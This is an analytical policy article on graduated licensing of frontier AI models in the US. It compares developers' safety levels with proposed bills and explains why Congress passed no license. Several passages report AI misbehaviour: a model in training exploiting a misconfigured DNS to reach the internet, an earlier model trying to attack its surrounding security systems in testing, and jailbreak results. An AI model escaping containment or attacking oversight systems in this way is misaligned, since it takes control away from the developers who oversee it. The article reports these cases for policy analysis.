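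Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met the new policy's automated-research threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot credited as co-author. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article citing Gizmodo, also reports the determination. Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

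The policy's plans at this threshold include logging all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for threats, and pursuing ambitious security research. The policy requires a pause only if one of the two conditions above is met. Because OpenAI and Google are releasing strong models, Anthropic would have trouble showing that no competitor was close.

Anthropic slowed down somewhat that month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports a new 14-day wait before the company uses a frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei also said the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The legislation he outlined at the same time might make companies wait 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. That is at least four times Anthropic's own 14-day wait,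 which fits the company's view that it can slow down only so much alone.

### Turning company levels into a license

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute took the labels of Anthropic's levels, added compute thresholds and attached government requirements.

| Level | Compute trigger | Capability trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | None | No meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program | Nothing | Nothing |
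| ASL-2 | None | Early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet useful | Register with a national authority | Safety audits by national authorities |
| ASL-3 | 10^26 FLOP | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | National authority approves a safety plan | National authorities approve an assessment showing that risk is below a set limit |
| ASL-4 | 10^27 FLOP | Potential to enable AI that matches human experts at all economically valuable mental work | International agency approves a safety plan | International agency certifies a formal proof of safety |

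The proposal is a graduated license in the strict sense because a developer at ASL-2 must register and accept audits, while a developer at ASL-3 needs approval both to train and to deploy. Anthropic's policy at the time would have let a company move up a level once the company itself judged its safeguards adequate.

The proposal has practical problems. ASL-2 has no compute trigger, so a developer deciding whether to register before training would have to predict the model's abilities. National authorities "wherever the model can be used" would conduct the audits and approve deployment, so a chatbot available in 50 countries might need 50 approvals unless those countries recognized one another's decisions.

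The Institute based the first three capability triggers on Anthropic's classification but had to write the fourth itself because Anthropic's first policy left ASL-4 undefined. In that policy, Anthropic committed to defining the tests for each level before developing models at the level below. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill also left its highest concern level undefined. Abilities that no system has yet are hard to describe, but postponing the definition prevents developers from knowing in advance where the strictest rules begin.

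The Institute proposed that before deploying an ASL-4 system, a developer must submit a formal proof that the system met specifications including "alignment with human values" and a kill switch that nobody could remove. This requirement was close to a ban, because nobody knows how to write human values as a mathematical specification, let alone prove that a large language model satisfies it.

In 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define each level's tests in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It also found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", so it now uses ASLs only to describe current safeguards. A law that copied the 2023 labels would therefore adopt a scheme that Anthropic no longer uses for planning.

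### Six points of comparison

The table compares the developers' ladders with the 2024 model bill and with S. 5616, the Romney group's bill.

| | 2024 model bill | S. 5616 | Developers' ladders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a tier | Compute, then test scores or closeness to the frontier | More than 10^26 operations | Dangerous abilities that the company finds or expects |
| Who classifies | Developer tests and reports; agency sets the thresholds | The statute; officials then judge the developer's results | The developer |
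| Security required | Protection against theft, which the agency scores | Government cybersecurity standards | Standards that the company chooses |
| Development or release | Both | Mainly release, with some duties during training | Both at OpenAI's Critical level; both at Anthropic if its conditions apply; broad release at Google |
| Who may change the rule | The agency, by regulation | Congress | The company; at Anthropic, the board |
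| What follows a breach | Criminal penalties, loss of permission, lawsuits | Fines; prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model | Internal investigation and correction |

The triggers for developers' safety levels are more closely tied to the danger itself than those for statutory tiers. A company can also act on a forecast of what its next model might do, as Anthropic did in November, without waiting for the finished model to fail a test. A regulator could do the same, but a developer that lost its license because of a forecast would probably challenge the forecast in court.

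Anthropic hopes for much stronger security across the industry than it promises for itself. For models that could help design novel biological weapons, it thinks developers would probably need security roughly in line with SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organization RAND. SL4 is meant to withstand standard operations by the most capable state hackers. In its own plan, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. A license could require SL4 of every company developing such models, but if none could meet it, the requirement would stop all development of them. Congress should decide beforehand whether it wants that.

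Companies can restrict development faster than an agency could. On September 20, a model OpenAI was training exploited a misconfigured domain name system, the service that looks up internet addresses, to gain limited internet access. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and has since built a control that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds. But OpenAI also decided when it was safe to resume, and a license with conditions on training could have given an outsider a say in that decision.

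Statutory tiers and developers' safety levels differ most in what follows a breach. Anthropic says it will investigate reports of noncompliance, correct substantiated problems and update its board every quarter. It must promptly tell the board about a substantiated violation that involves a material safety risk, but it "may" tell the public. The policy sets no fine and gives no outsider the power to enforce it.

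State laws such as California's SB 53 penalize companies for violating their own published frameworks. Anthropic addresses its duties under these laws in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so violating the policy would not necessarily break the law. Calvin argues that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than the policy and contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. If he is right, lawmakers who want to enforce a developer's safety levels need to specify what the enforceable document must contain.

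### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its unreleased Astra model. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical cyber model as one that can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

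OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known flaws, and it scored 100%. That result was hard to interpret because Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 more recent serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

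OpenAI then had to satisfy itself that its safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in 12, though separate filters might catch some of those. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

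The company concluded that the remaining risk was low enough for release. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a program called Daybreak Blue. It had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back some large runs for longer, restarting one on August 28.

No proposal discussed here was in force, so the last column of the next table is inferred. It is based on the assumption that Astra used more than 10^26 operations in training. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a figure, but outside estimates put even xAI's older Grok-3 above that amount.

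| Proposal | What its text requires | Inference for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model bill | Permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment of a high-concern system | Near the frontier, so high-concern from the start; OpenAI would have needed permission to train it as well as to release it |
| Romney framework, April 2024 | Notice before training; evaluation and a license before release, with terms that depend on risk | A license for limited public use, or for vetted customers only |
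| S. 5616, December 2024 | Evaluation and notice before release; officials may review and prohibit | OpenAI could have released it unless officials intervened |

The model bill would have involved the government earliest, because officials would have examined OpenAI's training plan, including its precautions against Astra's escape, before Astra existed. If OpenAI had applied for a deployment permit on September 1 and the panel had used its full 60 days, the decision would have come on October 31. The panel could have attached the same limit on cyber functions that OpenAI chose for itself.

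Astra might also have belonged in the bill's top tier. If the bill had become law when the Center announced it in April 2024, the agency would have had until October 2026 to set deployment conditions for that tier. OpenAI could have been ready to release a top-tier model a month before that deadline.

Astra would have been difficult to license under the Romney framework because it had two versions. Ordinary customers got one that refuses advanced hacking requests, while a few testers got one that accepts them. An official could have licensed each version separately, which is probably the most sensible reading, but the framework grades whole models. If the official had judged Astra by its more dangerous version, ordinary customers might have lost access to the safer one.

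S. 5616 might have had the least effect. If OpenAI had filed its notice on September 1 and the office had accepted it that day, a review could have run until November 30 and a prohibition could have come on December 5, three months after the release. If OpenAI had filed on August 7, when it first suspected the Critical level, those dates would have been November 5 and November 10. The review would have had to be much faster to be useful.

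The bill would also have missed the risk that a model attacks systems on its own initiative, because its evaluation measures how much a model helps a person. That measure suits OpenAI's tests of Astra as a hacking tool, but OpenAI also tests for that risk, and its safety levels cover both problems.

All three proposals might have led to the same restricted release, but under a license, someone outside OpenAI would have had to agree that the restrictions were sufficient.

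### The case for adopting the developers' levels

One argument for writing these levels into law is that they describe dangers more exactly than a compute threshold does. An examiner can tell from OpenAI's definition of Critical what to look for. The levels also already influence legislation, and GovAI calls developers' frameworks a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

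Developers can also update their levels faster than Congress can amend a statute. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

Despite these advantages, the levels are less specific than they first appear. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, and it now says it cannot give highly specific detail about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It has repeatedly revised its threshold for automated research, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI defines its Critical level fairly exactly, but it requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves most of the decision to whoever applies the standard.

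Developers' safety levels are also not always current. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework as models approached or crossed thresholds first outlined in a document that largely dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI released its first High cyber model in February and designated its first Critical one in September. The 2025 framework has no level above Critical, so a later, far more dangerous model would get the same label as Astra.

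The developers' safety levels also don't match each other. If Congress told each developer to follow its own levels, a model with Astra's hacking abilities would be at OpenAI's top level, but Anthropic would have no cyber threshold to apply to it. A law that treats competitors equally needs one common set of levels. The developers' definitions could supply much of the wording, but someone else would have to reconcile them.

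### The objection that developers grade themselves

The opposite argument is that companies write and revise their own safety levels and judge their own compliance, so adopting those levels in law would let the regulated firms regulate themselves. Anthropic's revisions provide some evidence for this. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) found that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer cover threats from sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it launched the first model protected under ASL-3.

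Anthropic justified the two changes by saying that the shorter interval produced rushed tests and that the dangers in question were more likely to come from jailbreaks than from an employee stealing the weights. Both reasons are plausible, and a good regulator would also relax a rule that made testing worse. But a federal agency would normally have to publish the proposed change, consider objections and defend its decision in court. Anthropic's board can approve a change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

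The best evidence on grading comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had accelerated by less than the factor of two that would meet its threshold. Zinner recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

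This shows how much can depend on a close judgment. It does not show that Anthropic graded itself dishonestly, since most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. But the public had little chance to check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

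Defenders of self-grading can point out that companies have recently reached inconvenient conclusions. OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating and delayed parts of the project. Anthropic disclosed that it had met the research threshold nine days before its shares were due to start trading. Both count in the companies' favor, although Anthropic made its disclosure in a filing to investors, who can sue over misleading statements, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

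Honest grading under voluntary safety levels is weak evidence of what companies would do if a high grade could keep them from getting a license. OpenAI could call Astra Critical and still release it once it was satisfied with its own safeguards. If the same label had meant a 60-day wait and a possible refusal, OpenAI would have had a much stronger reason to decide that the evidence fell just short of Critical.

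The objection is stronger against letting developers apply and revise the levels than against borrowing their definitions. Congress could copy OpenAI's definition of a Critical cyber model into a statute, have an agency or independent evaluators apply it, and let the agency update it. If the statute instead automatically adopted each revision of OpenAI's framework, OpenAI could change the law for its competitors. The Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), where a statute let large coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry.

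Anthropic's policy says that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. A government examiner could see evidence companies have good reason to keep from competitors. METR read the redacted material but could only publish an opinion, whereas a licensing agency with the same access could refuse permission.

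## Why no graduated license was enacted

Congress never voted on a graduated license for frontier models because no bill contained one. Some proposals included a license, but they either never became bills or became bills only after the license was removed. The remaining questions are why legislators avoided licensing and why the milder bills they wrote instead also failed to pass.

### What happened to each proposal

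When Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced their licensing framework in September 2023, they promised bill text by the end of the year, but none appeared. Their September 2025 bill required testing instead of a license. A year later, they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on it, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The Center for AI Policy published its model bill in April 2024 without a sponsor. No member of Congress adopted it, so no committee had to consider it.

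Senator Romney's group introduced S. 5616 on December 19, 2024, without the license proposed in the framework. Only 15 days, including the holidays, remained in that Congress, so no committee could realistically have held a hearing. The bill's failure is therefore weak evidence of what other senators thought of it.

Representative Jayapal revived the idea of licensing in October 2026 with her charter framework. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States, according to a press release from Jayapal's office, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Swenson, 2026). Broadband Breakfast adds that a company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, that charters would need reapproval every ten years, and that high-risk systems would need federal approval before release.

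The framework also includes many provisions that have little to do with dangerous models. Companies would have to give a union representative a seat on the board, could not own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, and might owe a new tax on their use of data. Each provision adds opponents who might have tolerated a license alone. Jayapal had not produced bill text by late November.

### A slow start in the Senate

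In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran much of the chamber's work on AI through a bipartisan working group. The group held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with technology executives and other guests, and published a roadmap in May 2024. The roadmap's main request was for funding, which IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* puts at at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation. WFTV reports the same sum over three years.

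Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame this process for part of what followed. They write that the roadmap contained little about guardrails, and that without public hearings neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg had objected to the closed forums from the start, so they are not neutral, but some Democrats share their disappointment. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado said in November 2026 that there was "a perception that we haven't done anything."

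The roadmap probably delayed legislation, because it appeared 16 months into a 24-month Congress and left the committees to draft bills. But it didn't stop anyone from drafting. Both licensing frameworks came out before it, and seven months after it the Commerce Committee sent the full Senate S. 3312, the bill with reporting duties for high-risk uses.

Secrecy is also a weak explanation for why licensing in particular was not enacted. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for licenses at a public hearing that the press covered heavily. Voters could easily have heard about the idea, but the promised bill text still didn't appear.

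### Industry changes its mind

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. The industry was never united behind his proposal. Christina Montgomery of IBM urged the same senators to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

Two years later Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Senator Ted Cruz asked what would happen if the United States adopted a heavy-handed system of prior approval like Europe's, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". The question was leading and not quite fair to Europe, whose AI Act does not make developers of general-purpose models wait for a license. But Altman did not defend a lighter license like the one he had once proposed.

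In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI moved partway back toward licensing by accepting compulsory federal evaluation. Neither the blueprint nor Anthropic's model bill included a licensing requirement.

The timing limits how much Altman's change of position can explain. Blumenthal and Hawley missed their deadline in 2023, months after Altman endorsed licensing, and Romney's group removed the license from its plan before Altman testified against prior approval. His testimony might have influenced the testing bill introduced four months later, in September 2025. But the bill's sponsors are two of the industry's harshest critics in the Senate and are unlikely to have taken his advice.

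Industry support did not guarantee action either. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. President Trump treated their support for rules as a reason for suspicion. WLRN reports that he responded by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

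### Open-source developers, investors and libertarians

Writers at Reason, the Cato Institute and The Federalist attacked the Center's model bill within weeks. The bill had no sponsor to lose, but the articles may have discouraged a member of Congress from becoming one. There is no good way to check, because congressional offices rarely announce that they considered sponsoring a bill and decided against it.

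In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. If the fund aimed to elect a Congress that would leave AI alone, it had little success. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Some of those voters were probably thinking of electricity bills rather than bioweapons, but few are likely to have wanted less regulation.

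Libertarian opposition more clearly stopped a bill that did not involve licensing. On September 16, 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The act would require a "kill switch" in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the company decide when to use it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, arguing that the mandate could cover search engines and medical software. He offered a committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy rejected the offer as another delay.

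Senator Rand Paul could block passage by unanimous consent on his own, but he could not have stopped a bill that had 60 votes and floor time. His objection is better evidence of how few AI bills get floor time than of libertarian influence.

Some legislators who want regulation also support open-source AI. Romney's framework set aside a license for open release, and Hickenlooper wants the Senate to promote open-source innovation while it writes safety rules. Open-source advocates' concerns probably affected how senators designed the proposals more than whether the proposals passed.

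### Competition with China

A US licensing requirement would delay the companies subject to it but not Chinese laboratories. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose California district includes much of Silicon Valley, names competition with China as the argument he hears against safety rules. Romney and his colleagues evidently expected this argument, since they called their bill the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act.

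The same rivalry makes Congress more willing to require licenses for chips. American companies already need a license to sell China their advanced AI chips. Records that a House committee chairman released in November 2026 showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. Both parties responded by demanding stricter controls, and leaders in both parties supported putting them in the annual defense bill. Legislators who want tighter export licenses accept licensing in principle but object to slowing American companies, which a domestic license for frontier models would do.

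Senator John Thune, the Republican majority leader, did not think the China argument applied to every rule. He told reporters in September that Congress could set guardrails against the gravest threats without harming the country's ability to stay ahead, according to Reuters. Liccardo wants to let American laboratories work with Chinese ones on shared safety tests. The China argument therefore helps explain why a waiting period was unpopular, but it does not explain why Congress also failed to pass rules without one.

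### A new president

The change of administration in January 2025 is an obvious candidate for the main cause. President Biden's officials had asked Congress to develop policy after his 2023 executive order. President Trump rescinded the order soon after taking office and has repeatedly said AI needs little regulation. In September 2026 he called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax" and said existing authorities gave the government adequate tools. Reuters took the second remark to mean that he would not sign a bill with new AI rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed. The subheading of Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) connects the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition.

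The threat of a veto matters long before a bill reaches the President, because a Republican who votes for a doomed bill annoys the White House without getting a law passed.

But licensing had stalled before Trump returned to office. From Altman's hearing in May 2023 until the end of 2024, President Biden wanted Congress to act and Democrats controlled the Senate, although Republicans controlled the House. In those 20 months, senators produced two frameworks that included licensing but did not put it in any bill.

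Trump's administration is also willing to control releases, as it showed with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026, but it objects to new statutory rules. One possible reason, suggested by its conduct, is that officials who can stop a model with a letter have little to gain from a law that would give the company published criteria, a deadline and a right to appeal.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. The voluntary accord relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". Opponents of legislation can now say that the companies have already accepted oversight. But the accord did not cause that month's Senate talks to collapse. Everett and Gold reported early on the morning of the signing that the talks were at a standstill.

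Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that the committee could not vote on it before the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress. He said he was frustrated by the delay.

### The fight over preemption

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law in two main ways. A federal ceiling stops states from going further than Congress, while a federal floor overrides only weaker state laws. Technology companies want something close to a ceiling so that they can follow one set of rules, but most Democratic proposals set a floor.

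Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) follows the dispute over state AI laws from July 1, 2025, when senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

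The Federal Trade Commission then proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the Commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Federal pressure may still have influenced Colorado, which replaced its act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

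In the House, the dispute has divided the main frontier bill's two authors. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposed the plan, saying at a conference that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

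Their Frontier Act limited the preemption of state law to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month.

A federal floor that states can exceed takes away much of what industry hoped to gain from a federal law. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, says the question is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not", and a floor would not provide one if all 50 states could add their own requirements. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are stricter than the federal law. If federal law required yearly audits and incident reports within 15 days, and a state required no audits but wanted reports within 24 hours, each law would be stricter on one point. A court could compare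 the laws duty by duty and keep the state's deadline, but Congress would have to instruct courts to do this.

Disagreement over whether to override state AI laws is an obstacle to any federal law on frontier models. Companies have less reason to accept federal duties if state laws remain in force, and Democrats won't give up those laws for a weak federal one. A licensing bill would face the same bargain. Democrats might give up more state law for a strong federal license than for a disclosure rule, but nobody has tested that.

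No state had enacted a safety law for frontier developers by the end of 2024, so Congress had no such law to preempt, and preemption can't explain why the licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024 failed.

### Advocates with little money

In May 2025, a month after the Center for AI Policy published its narrower redraft, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, asked the public for donations. He wrote that the Center could not get money from its traditional donors and would have to close in about 30 days without more funding. The Center then ran out of money, so the only group that had written a graduated license in full statutory language could no longer ask legislators to introduce it.

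More money earlier might have helped the model bill. With a sponsor in April 2024, it would have had eight months in that Congress, compared with 15 days for S. 5616. But the Center's lack of money can't explain why senators with their own staff, committee seats and access to the press dropped the license from two other proposals.

By September 2026, advocates had many allies in Congress. Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, but he didn't hold one. Some advocates have also sought stricter measures than licensing. The group Irreplaceable started a seven-figure campaign in December to halt all frontier AI development, according to WPXI.

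### What happened to measures without a license

If the license were the main obstacle, bills without one should have done noticeably better.

| Measure | What it does or would do | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3312 | Reports and self-certification for high-risk uses | Cleared committee; lapsed in January 2025 |
| House Science Committee bills, 2026 | Research and technology programs | Eleven cleared committee; no floor vote by mid-September |
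| AI Emergency Button Act, 2026 | Kill switch under the company's control | One senator blocked a request to fast-track it |
| Frontier Act, 2026 | Audits, incident reports and emergency suspension | Sent to committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Passed the legislature; governor vetoed it |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Law |
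| New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Law |

Congress has not enacted AI bills without a license either. S. 3312 had bipartisan sponsors and committee approval, but it lapsed on the same day as S. 5616. Even research programs, which hardly anyone opposes, had not reached the House floor two months after clearing committee. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". His June draft was so broad that as many as eight committees would have shared it, so he and Trahan split it up. Fewer than one bill in 50 became law in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, so part of the reason no graduated license was enacted is that most bills fail regardless of their content.

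California's experience suggests that a rule that can stop a release is politically harder to enact than one that requires disclosure. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have kept some models off the market, but a year later he signed SB 53, which requires disclosure and does not block releases. The legislature and much of the lobbying were the same both times. The comparison is rough, because SB 1047 was not a licensing bill and the two bills differed in other ways.

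Industry does not always succeed in blocking AI bills it opposes. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, were enacted. Most of the bills had nothing to do with frontier models, but the rate is far higher than in Congress. Disclosure bills can still fail. In Utah, Fiefia withdrew his bill that would have required companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

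In 2023 and 2024, supporters of licensing ran out of time. Senators spent most of that Congress on forums and frameworks, and the only complete bill text came from a group with no sponsor in Congress. Romney's group had a bill with only two weeks left, and by then it had chosen a power to block that looked easier to pass. From 2025, the veto threat was the largest obstacle, and preemption kept the parties from agreeing on bills that might have attracted enough Republicans to matter.

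The other explanations account for less. Competition with China and the industry's reversal made prior approval harder to defend, which helps explain why later bills avoided it, but not why proposals for kill switches and audits also failed. The libertarian campaign and the Center's lack of money probably had their greatest effect on the model bill, which was a long way from passing anyway.

A license might not have passed even without these obstacles. Two groups of senators independently dropped the provision before introducing their bills, which sponsors usually do when they think a provision will lose them votes.

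### After the midterms

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so four Republican senators would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted and no Democrat defected, that would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

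Some Democrats would vote against some versions of a licensing bill. *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, a law firm's analysis in the National Law Review, says Democrats agree on the need for guardrails but differ on licensing, charters, liability and taxes. It predicts hearings and document requests first, and says comprehensive legislation may not pass unless there is a major AI incident. It also notes that sponsors can attach a provision to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense authorization, which a president is less willing to veto. Chip controls are taking that route, but a whole licensing regime would be harder to fit into such a bill.

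Public opinion favors AI regulation. The same analysis cites an October survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more of it, and an AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Neither poll measured support for a license, and a voter who wants more regulation might be satisfied with audits.

Several House plans were in circulation by the end of November, but none, as reported, included a license for frontier models. Besides the floor on preemption, Trahan's outline would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Representative Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, was drafting what he called "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill", also with a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that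 he also wanted his shutdown bill passed before the old Congress ended. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released an outline of another bill.

In the Senate, the argument was partly about who would write the rules. Hickenlooper (2026), in a November 19 letter to the two candidates for majority leader, suggested a select committee on AI to work alongside the existing committees. He asked for independent evaluation of models and action on cyber and biological risks, and wanted the Senate to consider banning AI systems from improving themselves, but did not mention licensing. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, the challenger, preferred a joint committee of both chambers and promised to pursue basic safety legislation within 100 days, including mandatory independent evaluations.

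A single committee might speed up bills that now pass through several, but the people who would lose control of those bills have reason to object. Cruz said taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details. In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel. Van Hollen lost the leadership vote to Schumer on December 1, and Schumer had not said whether he supported a new committee.

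In January, Senator Sanders plans to reintroduce his proposed ban on superintelligence and pause on advanced AI, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Companies might need permission from his proposed federal department to resume work, depending on the safety requirements it set.

In early December, WPXI listed the leading ideas in Congress as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports, transparency rules and kill switches. Licensing was not on the list. The closest proposal with a powerful sponsor was Senator Cantwell's plan for independent audits before release. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee.
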